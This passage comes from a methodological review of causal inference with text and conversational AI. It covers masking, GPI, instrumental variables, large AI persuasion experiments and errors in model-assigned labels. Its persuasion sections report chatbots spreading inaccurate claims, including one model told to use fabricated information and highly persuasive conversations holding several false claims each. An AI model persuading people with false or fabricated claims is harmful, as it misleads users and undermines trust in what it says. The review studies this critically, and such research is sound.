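Masking removed most of the bias in every setting. Adding the penalty kept 87% to 98% of the propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 16% to 27% under masking alone. But it nearly doubled the error when confounding was strong and the outcome was yes-or-no. Some extreme scores may reflect the true confounders, and forcing those scores towards the middle can discard information needed for the adjustment.

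The test also favoured masking, because the researchers derived the confounders from the masked text, so the hidden words carried no confounding. In real text, a masked word like "might" could both make an answer tentative and convey that a loan's interest rate can change.

Neubrander and colleagues then returned to complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and asked whether hedging affects the chance of a timely response. They paired complaints that had received a late response with similar ones that had received a timely response and kept the 4,000 closest pairs. The unadjusted difference was −3.3 percentage points. With masking, it was −0.6 (95% interval from −3.5 to 2.3).

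The paper concludes that hedging has no effect, but the interval around the adjusted estimate includes the unadjusted estimate, so the data can't show that adjustment changed anything. The figures also come from a sample in which half of the complaints were late by design, although late responses are uncommon in practice.

The main limitation of masking is that it requires a list of the words to mask. Such a list is easy to write for hedges but hard for empathy, or for confidence conveyed by a blunt recommendation with no caveats. If the list omits "perhaps" and "it may be worth", a good model can still infer the treatment from them. The penalty doesn't require a word list, and with strong confounding it removed much of the bias on its own, though in three of the four settings it removed less than the two methods combined.

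### GenAI-Powered Inference

*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) starts from the activations of the model that wrote the text. Its method, GenAI-Powered Inference (GPI), has five steps.

1. An open model writes the texts, or repeats existing texts word for word, with settings that make it always give the same output for the same prompt.
2. The researcher saves the model's final-layer activations for the last token of each text. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
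3. A neural network compresses that list into a shorter one, called the deconfounder. From the deconfounder, it predicts the outcome separately for texts with and without the feature.
4. Another model estimates the propensity score from the deconfounder, not from the original 4,096 numbers.
5. Double machine learning combines the predictions and the propensity scores into an estimate of the effect.

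The third step is meant to keep the treatment out of the deconfounder. The network makes separate predictions for the two groups, so storing the treatment there doesn't improve them. But the training doesn't prevent the network from storing it, and Imai and Nakamura warn that a deconfounder that is too long can destroy overlap.

Double machine learning protects the estimate against moderate errors in the prediction models. For each text, it calculates

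μ₁ − μ₀ + T(Y − μ₁)/π − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − π),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the predicted outcomes with and without the feature and π is the propensity score. The estimate is the average over all texts. Suppose a confident answer has predictions of 62 and 60, a propensity score of 0.8 and an actual score of 67. It contributes 2 + 5/0.8 = 8.25. With a propensity score of 0.01, it would contribute 502, so the method still needs overlap.

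With cross-fitting, the two kinds of error roughly multiply, so the estimate can be accurate even when both models are only fairly good.

The key assumption is separability, which means that a writer could change the treatment feature without changing any confounder. In an example from Imai and Nakamura's earlier version, *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the treatment is a male pronoun and the confounder is the person's profession. Separability holds because "He is a lawyer" can become "She is a lawyer". It fails if the treatment is the title "Mr." and the confounder is a male pronoun, because changing "Mr. Zhou said he would pay" to "Mrs. Zhou" also forces a change of pronoun.

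The earlier version also gives detailed results from simulations with 4,000 politicians' biographies written by Llama 3. Where separability was likely to hold, the treatment was any mention of military service. The comparison method applies double machine learning to embeddings from BERT, an older language model, which it retrains for each study. The table shows average absolute errors when Llama 3 repeated existing texts. The true effect was between 10 and 20.

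| Separability | Confounding | No adjustment | GPI | BERT with double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to hold | Moderate | 7.95 | 1.05 | 2.09 |
| Likely to hold | Strong | 86.0 | 15.1 | 208 |
| Likely to fail | Moderate | 4.39 | 5.90 | 12.1 |
| Likely to fail | Strong | 44.0 | 66.8 | 207 |

GPI did best when separability held, although under strong confounding its average error was about as large as the effect itself. When separability failed, GPI did worse than no adjustment, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true effect. So a researcher who isn't sure she can separate her feature from the confounders can't assume that adjusting is safer than not adjusting.

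Imai and Nakamura also applied GPI to people's ratings of the Wikipedia biographies that Fong and Grimmer had collected. GPI estimated that mentioning military service raised ratings by 4.9 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Double machine learning with BERT gave an implausible estimate of 45.7 points, and all 5,291 of its propensity scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99. Imai (2026), *GenAI-Powered Inference*, slides for a talk at Yale, adds "war" to the list of military keywords. GPI then gives 5.5 points, and double machine learning with BERT gives −67.8. The keywords may not be the only difference between the two runs, but a change from 46 to −68 on a 100-point scale shows that double machine learning with BERT is not working here.

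GPI's interval is probably too narrow, though. It assumes the ratings are independent, but each biography received about four. Only 7% of the ratings were of biographies that mentioned military service, so there were probably fewer than 100 such biographies.

The Hong Kong experiment is a better test. Fong and Grimmer combined the arguments at random, so an ordinary regression on those arguments gives a benchmark for the effect of mentioning the US commitment.

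| Method | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the randomised arguments | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| GPI | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| BERT, outcome predictions only | 26.6 | 1.7 |
| BERT with double machine learning | 24.4 | 2.8 |

GPI was close to the benchmark in both 2019 and 2020. The BERT methods were far off in 2019, but in 2020 double machine learning with BERT came slightly closer than GPI. The design left little confounding, so these results show that GPI adds little error to a good experiment, but not how well it would correct a badly confounded one.

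Like steering, GPI needs access to a model's activations. If a chatbot is closed, researchers can have an open model repeat its answers and use the open model's activations instead. In the simulations, having the model repeat existing texts gave more precise estimates than using the activations from when it first wrote them. The full activations for all tokens are guaranteed to contain everything in the text, since the model produces the text from them, but the last token's activations may not. Imai and Nakamura report that using only the last token's activations generally works well, and recommend a sensitivity analysis like that of Lin and colleagues when the confounders are complex.

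### Features as readers perceive them

Readers may disagree about whether an answer sounds confident. The methods above estimate the effect of confident wording, but a researcher may want the effect of perceiving confidence. She can't just compare readers who thought the answer sounded confident with readers who didn't, since trusting people may be more likely both to perceive confidence and to take advice.

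Imai and Nakamura address this with an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing the perception. They use the wording as the instrument. Suppose that, with the rest of the text held fixed, confident wording raises the share of readers who perceive confidence from 30% to 80% and raises the average score by 1 point. The estimated effect of perceiving confidence is then 1/0.5 = 2 points. This estimate applies only to readers who perceive confidence when the wording is confident but not when it isn't.

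The calculation reasonably assumes that confident wording never makes anyone less likely to perceive confidence. It also assumes that wording has no effect on readers who don't notice it, which Imai and Nakamura acknowledge may not be credible, since people can respond to tone without being aware of it. Asking readers about their perceptions is also awkward. Asking before the outcome is measured draws attention to the wording. If asked afterwards, readers may describe an answer as confident because they have just decided to follow it.

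### How much treatment information to remove

A confounder is by definition related to the treatment, so removing everything that predicts the treatment also removes the confounders. Neubrander and colleagues make this objection to concept erasure, and it also applies to residualisation. To avoid the problem, they hide the treatment words and train the model to predict the treatment from the rest of the text, so that it learns which other features differ between the groups.

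Imai and Nakamura deliberately do not train the deconfounder to predict the treatment. The activations determine the text, which determines the treatment, so a network trained to predict the treatment from the activations would learn to recover it, and overlap would disappear.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because predicting the treatment is harmful only when the network's input includes the words that define it. Leaving out treatment prediction can also bias the estimate. Suppose readers' scores typically vary by 20 points for reasons unrelated to the text. A network trained only to predict those scores could easily fail to capture the number of claims, because each claim raises the score by only 1.5 points. In the loan example, this omission would add 1.8 points to a true effect of 1. Double machine learning wouldn't correct the error, because the outcome and propensity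 models both use the same deconfounder.

Neubrander and colleagues found something similar with TextCause, an earlier method that isn't trained to predict the treatment. With yes-or-no outcomes, its errors were almost the same as with no adjustment. But TextCause differs from GPI in other ways too, and neither team tested the other's method.

Removing all treatment information is safer when the treatment is independent of everything the researcher needs to adjust for. In *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation*, Feng, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied discounts at the Chinese retailer JD.com, which had randomised prices in a trial. If a product's title says "clearance" because of the discount, that word reveals the treatment and isn't a confounder. They therefore penalise the model for storing information about the treatment. Removing this information is riskier when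 a researcher randomises whole texts, because the feature she is studying may still occur alongside others she needs to adjust for.

### Choosing an adjustment and reporting it

| Situation | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| The researcher can name and code the main confounders | Adjust for those codes directly |
| A list of words defines the feature | Masking |
| No word list is possible, but a writer could change the feature alone | GPI |
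| Coders find that the other features hardly differ between groups | Compare the groups directly, perhaps with a residualised embedding to see how the effect varies by topic |
| The feature never occurs without another one | New texts, because no adjustment can separate the effects |

With any method, researchers should report how accurately the representation predicts the treatment in new texts, and show the distribution of propensity scores in each group before altering any scores. In Imai and Nakamura's simulations, GPI's scores for untreated texts clustered near zero when separability failed, which was a useful warning sign. The scores from BERT with double machine learning were a less reliable warning because they could be spread out even when its estimates were badly wrong.

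If a researcher drops texts with extreme scores, she should report how many, because the estimand is then the average effect among the remaining texts. If she uses a penalty or concept erasure, the method itself produces good scores, so they aren't evidence that it works.

The researcher also needs evidence that the adjustment kept the confounders. She can have people count the claims in a sample of answers, then test whether the representation still predicts that count. She can also add a hand-coded confounder and see how much the estimate changes. Imai and Nakamura (2025) did this in *GenAI-Powered Inference* (GPI), in a study of Chinese censorship where the text was a confounder and not the treatment. Adding the frequency of 60 sensitive keywords changed GPI's estimates by about 5% on average, while estimates from an older text-matching method changed by about 100%.

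Those figures overstate the difference between the methods, because GPI used all 75,324 posts and the matching method used only 879. With the same 879 posts, GPI's estimates changed by 20% to 25%. A small change also doesn't rule out bias from confounders that nobody has coded.

Repeating the analysis with another model's representation takes little extra work and can reveal that a result depends on the choice of model. Imai and Nakamura reanalysed Blumenau and Lauderdale's political arguments with three open models and got similar rankings of the rhetorical elements from all three. The report should also include the unadjusted estimate, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the adjustment.

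A more demanding test is to have a person or a model change only the feature of interest in some of the texts, collect new responses and reapply the same method. If the new estimate differs greatly from the old one, either the edits changed something else or the original adjustment missed a confounder.

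## Conversations in which the user shapes the treatment

The methods described so far assume that the researcher decides which text each person reads. In a conversation, the researcher can choose only the chatbot, its instructions and perhaps its opening message, because what it writes later depends on the user's replies. The chatbot will give Amina a page of figures if she asks for evidence that a smaller loan would suit her better, but it probably won't if she just writes "ok".

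Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll randomly assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll escalates it with an insult. The traits that made their conversations different may also affect the outcome, their opinion of democratic institutions. Comparing rude conversations with polite ones would therefore partly compare trolls with therapists, even though the researcher assigned the chatbots at random.

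When researchers count something in the transcripts and regress belief change on it, they can mistake a difference between users for an effect of the AI. Suppose they count claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation. Half of the users are open-minded. They ask for evidence, hear 20 claims and change their belief by 10 points. The others ask for less evidence, hear 10 claims and change by 4 points. Suppose also that the claims have no effect, so everyone would have changed just as much without them. The regression will still give (10 − 4)/(20 − 10) = 0.6 points per claim. If stubborn users are the ones who ask for evidence, claims will instead seem to reduce belief change.

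The researcher could adjust for what users write, such as a request for evidence, because it appears in the transcript. But people who make the same request may still differ in how open-minded they are. The chatbot's earlier messages also influence users' later ones, so adjusting for the later messages can remove some of the effect she wants to measure.

### What a researcher can randomise

"The effect of the conversation" can mean several things, which Fresh and Shin separate. The table shows five of them.

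| What differs | What identifies the effect |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's instructions | Randomising the instructions |
| The opening message | Randomising the opening message |
| One later message, after the same conversation up to that point | Randomising that message |
| A feature of the whole conversation, such as rudeness | Randomisation and further assumptions |
| Total exposure to a feature, such as the number of claims | Randomisation and further assumptions |

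The effect of the instructions is an average over all the conversations they produce, including those the user steers somewhere unexpected. The researcher still has to keep the chatbot otherwise the same for everyone. If it stores the arguments that worked on one participant and uses them on the next, the first participant's conversation affects the second's treatment, which is a form of interference.

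### Randomised instructions as instruments

To estimate the effect per claim, researchers can treat a randomised instruction as an instrumental variable, as Imai and Nakamura did with wording when they studied readers' perceptions. Suppose a chatbot with an instruction to use plenty of facts makes 10 more claims on average than one without it, and moves people 3 points further. The estimate is

difference in belief change / difference in claims = 3/10 = 0.3 points per claim.

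Open-minded users no longer distort the result, because randomisation makes them equally common in both groups on average. But the calculation attributes all 3 points to the claims. If the instruction also makes the chatbot's tone more authoritative, and that tone adds 1 point, the claims account for only 2 points and the true figure is 0.2.

The two main conditions are the same as for wording. The instruction must affect beliefs only by changing the number of claims (the exclusion restriction), and it must never reduce the number anyone hears (monotonicity).

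The exclusion restriction is hard to defend because instructions also affect style and length. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that limiting length can make a model less persuasive.

Monotonicity can fail if some users dislike being lectured. Suppose the instruction adds 15 claims for 80% of users, but the other 20% get bored, leave early and hear 5 fewer. The average increase is 11 claims. If each claim raises persuasion by 0.2 points for those who stay and 0.6 for those who leave, the average gain is 0.8 × 15 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 5 × 0.6 = 1.8 points. Dividing by 11 gives 0.16 points per claim, which is smaller than the per-claim effect for any user.

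Even if both conditions hold, the estimate gives the most weight to users whose conversations change most in response to the chatbot's instructions. It provides little information about users who would end the chat after two messages regardless of those instructions.

### The Levers experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) randomised instructions in a study of 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted 2 to 10 turns and averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

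The researchers randomised which model participants talked to, what extra training it had, whether it received information about the participant, and what instructions it followed. One set of instructions was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to use facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to social norms, connect the issue to the participant's moral values, or draw out the participant's views before arguing (known as deep canvassing). The last two were to use debating techniques and to choose freely among all the strategies.

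| Change | Difference in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | +2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | +3.60 |
| Model with ten times the training compute | +1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, open models | +2.32 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, companies' finished models | +0.63 |
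| Further training on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts instead of the basic instruction | +2.29 |
| Information about the participant | +0.43 |

Of the eight instructions, the one to use facts moved people the most, by 10.60 points compared with the control group. The basic instruction moved them by 8.34 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than that. Personalisation added no more than 1 point in any version tested.

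The estimate for training compute is less certain than the others because the researchers could randomise which model people talked to, but could not vary a model's size independently of its other features. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with an increase of 1.83 points. Among companies' finished models, the increase was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

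Between 2% and 4% of participants dropped out after assignment, at somewhat different rates across conditions. Filling in their missing answers with their initial attitudes left the main results unchanged. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### From instructions to claims

To find out why some conditions persuaded more, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract all the conversations' fact-checkable claims, 466,769 in total. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers on 198 messages, although all of those messages came from a single version of GPT-4o.

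They then averaged the number of claims and the final attitude for each of the eight instructions in each of four sets of conversations, and fitted a line through these averages. Because the instructions were assigned at random, this removes the bias from open-minded users who ask for more evidence. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

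The estimated correlation is 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the number of claims might track the differences between instructions almost perfectly or hardly at all. The interval is this wide because there were only eight instructions, and adding thousands of participants would not increase that number.

The exclusion restriction is also implausible here, because the researchers wrote the instructions to produce different kinds of persuasion. A chatbot that begins by asking about the user's views makes fewer claims, but it also spends less of the conversation arguing. The slope of 0.30 attributes the whole difference to the number of claims.

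The experiments allow a rough test of exclusion, because the reward model also increased the number of claims. This model predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 possible replies would be, and the software sent the one with the highest score. In the open models, this added 1.15 claims and 2.32 points of persuasion, or about 2 points per claim, nearly seven times the figure from the instructions. The two figures should agree if every claim had the same effect and nothing else mattered. Diminishing returns may explain part of the gap, since an extra claim could matter more to someone who has heard five than to someone who has heard 25. But because replies were selected for their predicted persuasiveness, they were probably better in other ways too.

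The second analysis used cross-fitting to predict the average number of claims in each randomised condition from the experiment, AI model, training, instructions and personalisation. The researchers then tested how much these predictions improved a regression of final attitudes on initial ones. Using the predictions instead of each conversation's own claim count again excludes the user's influence on that count.

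They compared this improvement with the improvement from predicting each condition's persuasiveness directly. Suppose initial attitudes explain 70% of the variation in final attitudes, adding predicted claims raises this to 70.44%, and adding the direct predictions raises it to 71%. Claims then account for 44% of what the conditions can explain. The actual share was 44% for all the conditions together and 75% for companies' finished models. These are large shares of the differences between conditions, not of the differences between people. They also include the effect of anything that varies with the number of claims, such as clearer writing if the models that make more claims also write more clearly.

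Results from removing facts, like those from adding them, suggest that facts make chatbots more persuasive. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, chatbots that could not use facts and evidence lost more than half of their persuasive effect in Canada and about 78% in Poland. But such chatbots have to fill their messages with something else, which may be less convincing for other reasons.

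### Inaccurate claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81% of claims scored above 50. The instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the shares were 56% and 70% in the second experiment, and 72% and 82% in the third.

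Persuasion and inaccuracy therefore rose together, but the false claims may not have caused the increase in persuasion. The researchers tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test was weak, though, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, or one more inaccurate claim every four conversations if each contains ten claims.

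A comparison of all the randomised conditions, adjusted for the total number of claims, showed no sign that conditions with more false claims persuaded more. A false claim may therefore persuade about as well as a true one. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody randomised accuracy while holding everything else fixed.

The result is worrying even if inaccurate claims are no more persuasive than accurate ones. The researchers used another prediction model to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. In these, the AI moved attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. It made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

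### An AI limited to human speed and length

Changing a chatbot's strategy changes its claims and its style of argument together. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) kept the strategy the same and limited how much the AI could write. The limit was one part of four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

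In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with an AI or a human, without being told which. The AIs included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to use facts. The human partners competed for cash prizes, and the debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Control participants chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

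| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Other participants talked to the AI with or without limits on its speed and message length. The next table compares each persuader with the unlimited AI in the same experiment, so the debaters' gap differs from the pooled figure above.

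| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Persuasion compared with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Limited AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unlimited AI | 294 | less than 1 | |

The limited AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6), so the limits removed the AI's whole advantage over the strongest human group.

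When asked for short messages, the models followed the requested length only loosely, so the researchers corrected each model's target every day. For example, if 40% of the conversations are complete, their messages average 60 words and the goal for the whole study is 51, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words. This matches the average length to the goal, but participants on different days talked to AIs with different instructions, so the treatment had hidden versions.

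### What the limits changed

The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, both by about 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, but by only 6 or 7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it gave.

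This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between claims and persuasion in transcripts. Both AIs were instructed to use facts, and users were randomly assigned to one or the other, so neither open-minded users nor a switch from facts to stories can explain the 4.2-point difference. The comparison is convincing evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write and how fast.

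The experiment doesn't show that the limited AI was less persuasive because it made fewer claims. That AI also had less room to explain each claim, kept people waiting for a minute and a half, and seemed 7.5 points more human. No group talked to an AI that was limited only in speed or only in length. If the 25 missing claims did account for all of the lost persuasion, each would be worth about 0.17 points, little more than half the figure from the Levers experiments.

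The debaters' results also show that something besides the number of claims matters. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of only four or five. The limited AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Either its terse, delayed claims were individually less persuasive, or the debaters made up for having fewer claims in some other way.

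Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. But nobody randomised the number of claims, and the conditions differed in who was persuading as well as in what they wrote. After adjusting for the number of claims, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI with the limited AI excluded and 1.4 points more persuasive with it included, though neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The change between the two estimates again suggests that the limited AI was less persuasive for the same number of claims.

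Accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well than all claims together, at 75%. Participants also seemed unable to detect false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Even if claims do matter, Hackenburg and colleagues point out several possible reasons. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The reason matters to a regulator, because a limit on the number of claims would do little if the AI could learn to choose the one argument that works.

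The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. The AI raised them by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The AI's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves. This may matter, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that more general information changed attitudes but not behaviour.

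The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among respondents from the first three experiments, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

### Separating claims from length

Two instructions that change claims and length in different proportions can help separate the effects of claims from those of length. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, randomised an instruction to be concise and another to avoid facts.

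| Instruction | AI's words per conversation | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,226 | 26.2 |
| Concise | 588 | 17.7 |
| No facts | 829 | 7.1 |

The concise instruction removed 638 words and 8.5 claims, while the no-facts instruction removed 397 words and 19.1 claims. Suppose, for illustration, that the first reduced persuasion by 2.34 points and the second by 4.22. With c for the effect of a claim and w for the effect of 100 words,

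8.5c + 6.38w = 2.34 and 19.1c + 3.97w = 4.22.

The solution is c = 0.2 and w = 0.1. A researcher who used only the concise instruction and ignored length would have calculated 2.34/8.5, or about 0.28 points per claim. Using both equations removes this error, but the estimates still depend on the assumption that the instructions changed nothing else that matters, such as tone or how specific the claims were.

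An instruction's effect on the number of claims also depends on the model. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused a persuasion prompt from the Levers experiments with a newer model, which made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the Levers experiments. That average covers many models and instructions, so the newer model may not explain the whole difference. Still, researchers who repeat an experiment with a new model should count the claims again.

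### Randomising a single message

Researchers can better isolate the effect of a message by randomising it during a conversation. Whenever a user asks a loan chatbot about fees, for example, the software could decide at random whether the reply includes a statistic. Users still decide whether to ask about fees, but not which version of the reply they get.

The result applies only to people who ask about fees. It is the effect of the whole message, including its length. It also includes everything that follows from the message, since a user may respond to a statistic with another question that changes the rest of the conversation.

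The same message can also mean different things in different conversations. Fresh and Shin give the example of telling somebody that you understand their concern, which seems sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after several dismissive replies. They suggest grouping conversations by features such as how civil the exchange has been so far, and estimating the message's effect within each group. An overall average would depend on how many conversations of each kind the study included.

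### Effects of a sequence of features

The order of messages may matter as well as their content. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) extends GenAI-Powered Inference from whole texts to sequences of segments, such as sentences. Each segment either has the feature of interest or lacks it, and the method is meant to estimate how the effect depends on where the feature appears.

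With ten sentences there are 1,024 possible sequences, and most will never occur in the data. Nakamura and Imai therefore don't compare two exact sequences. They ask what the average response would be if the feature became more or less common at a given position. If p is the probability that a segment has the feature, given which earlier segments had it, the new probability is

q = δp / (δp + 1 − p).

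The researcher chooses δ, which multiplies the odds that the feature occurs. If the original probability p is 0.4 and δ is 2, the new probability q is 0.8/1.4, or 57%. If the feature never occurs at some point in a sequence, p and q are both 0, so the researcher never has to guess the effect of an unseen sequence. To study the first sentence, the researcher varies δ there and leaves it at 1 everywhere else.

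Like the single-text version, the method uses a language model's activations to summarise the confounders, but separately for each segment. It relies on several assumptions.

- The researcher assigns complete texts at random, people respond after reading the whole text, and nobody's text affects anyone else.
- A writer could change the feature in a segment without changing that segment's confounders, although later segments may change as a result.
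- Whatever the confounders so far, the feature's presence and absence both remain reasonably likely compared with their usual probabilities at that point.
- The activations contain everything relevant, and the prediction models are accurate enough. The estimate lacks the double robustness of the standard method, so one good prediction model can't make up for a bad one.

In simulations with 2,000 to 5,000 observations, the confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. But the simulated data were numbers instead of real sentences, and Nakamura and Imai generated them so that the assumptions would hold.

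Nakamura and Imai also reanalysed the 2,085 people in Fong and Grimmer's Hong Kong experiments who had read two arguments. Making the US commitment more common in the first position clearly changed average support for the protesters, but doing so in the second had much less effect. This fits earlier evidence that order matters in surveys. However, they plot the two positions as separate curves with separate intervals, which is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct test would be.

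The method doesn't carry over directly to a live conversation because its first assumption fails. Unlike the text of a printed argument, a chatbot's second message depends on the user's reply to the first. Two people who receive the same first message may get different second messages because one is more open-minded, and the transcript may not show why.

A researcher can avoid this problem by randomising the instructions again at each turn, as some medical trials do with treatments. With two turns, the chatbot could give evidence or ask a question in each, which makes four possible sequences. To estimate the effect of the order of the instructions, the researcher compares users assigned to evidence and then a question with users assigned to the reverse. Intention to treat applies here too, so the analysis keeps users who leave after the first turn in their assigned group.

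## Language models as coders and simulated participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers now use language models for parts of the work. A model can serve as a coder, which records whether each text has a certain feature, or as a simulated participant, which reads a text and answers as a person might. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) argues that simulation needs much stronger evidence than coding. Anyone can check a label against the text, but a simulated answer is a prediction of how people would respond if they read it.

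### How label errors change an estimate

Suppose half of 10,000 loan answers are confident, and a model labels both confident and tentative answers correctly 90% of the time. Then 90% of the answers labelled confident are confident, and so are 10% of those labelled tentative. If the errors are random, the difference between the two labelled groups is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the true effect, so a 4-point effect would be measured as 3.2 points.

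Labelling errors shrink the estimated effect more when the feature is rare. If only 10% of the answers are confident and the labels are still 90% accurate, half of the answers labelled confident are really tentative, and a 4-point effect shrinks to about 2 points.

Labelling errors that are correlated with the outcome can bias the estimated effect in either direction. Suppose confidence has no effect on readers' ratings, and confident and tentative answers both average 60. A model that mistakes good writing for confidence might mislabel the 10% of tentative answers that readers rate highest, which average 70, and the 10% of confident answers they rate lowest, which average 50. Its labels are still 90% accurate, but the answers labelled confident now average 62 and the others 58. The researcher would estimate a 4-point effect when the true effect is zero. The opposite mistakes would produce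 an estimate of −4 points.

Conversations make these errors more likely because a coder who sees the user agreeing may judge the chatbot's earlier messages to be more confident. Researchers should therefore hide the user's later replies and ratings from both human and model coders.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found errors of this kind among the labels a small language model had given 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements, marking each as remote or not. With the model's labels, remote jobs seemed to pay about 9% more than similar office jobs. After correction, the gap was about 15%.

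The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the missed jobs paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. It tended to miss jobs that mentioned remote work once in a long advertisement, and long advertisements were usually for better-paid jobs. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared. A researcher who checked only the jobs labelled remote would have found few errors, because the model rarely labelled an office job as remote. Adding more advertisements wouldn't have reduced the bias, because the model would have made the same kinds of mistakes on them.

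### How often model labels change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 social science coding tasks. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses using the models' labels, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels.

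With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the differences that were not significant with human labels became significant. Of the differences that were significant with human labels, 32% lost significance and 4% changed direction. The team's overall error rate, which weights these two groups equally, was about 31% for the best models, 50% for the smallest, and 53% for random labels.

These rates probably overstate the problem for current models, since all 18 models tested date from 2025 or earlier. A few wrong labels can also move a result across the 5% significance threshold, even if the estimated difference hardly changes. On the other hand, the researchers had removed texts that human coders disagreed about, which made the tasks easier than real ones.

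Their results also show how much the choice of model and prompt can affect a finding. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Researchers should therefore choose the model and prompt before seeing any effects, and report every combination they tried.

Newer models agree with human coders about as well as human coders agree with each other. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded texts from 14 political science studies themselves and had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, apply the same rules. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, their agreement averaged 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In those studies, agreement with the human coders was between 0.47 and 0.64 for every model but the oldest.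 The human coders worked without training or discussion, so a practised team would have set a higher standard.

Models and people also tended to disagree about the same texts, which suggests that vague coding rules cause many apparent errors. A clearer codebook for one study raised agreement among the human coders from 0.27 to 0.64.

Good agreement between a model's labels and human labels doesn't show that the remaining errors are unrelated to the outcome. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed two published studies and found that a model's correlation with human labels didn't reliably predict how biased the resulting estimate was. In one of the studies reanalysed in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), replacing human labels with a model's reversed the sign of the estimated effect.

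### Correcting the labels with a human-coded subset

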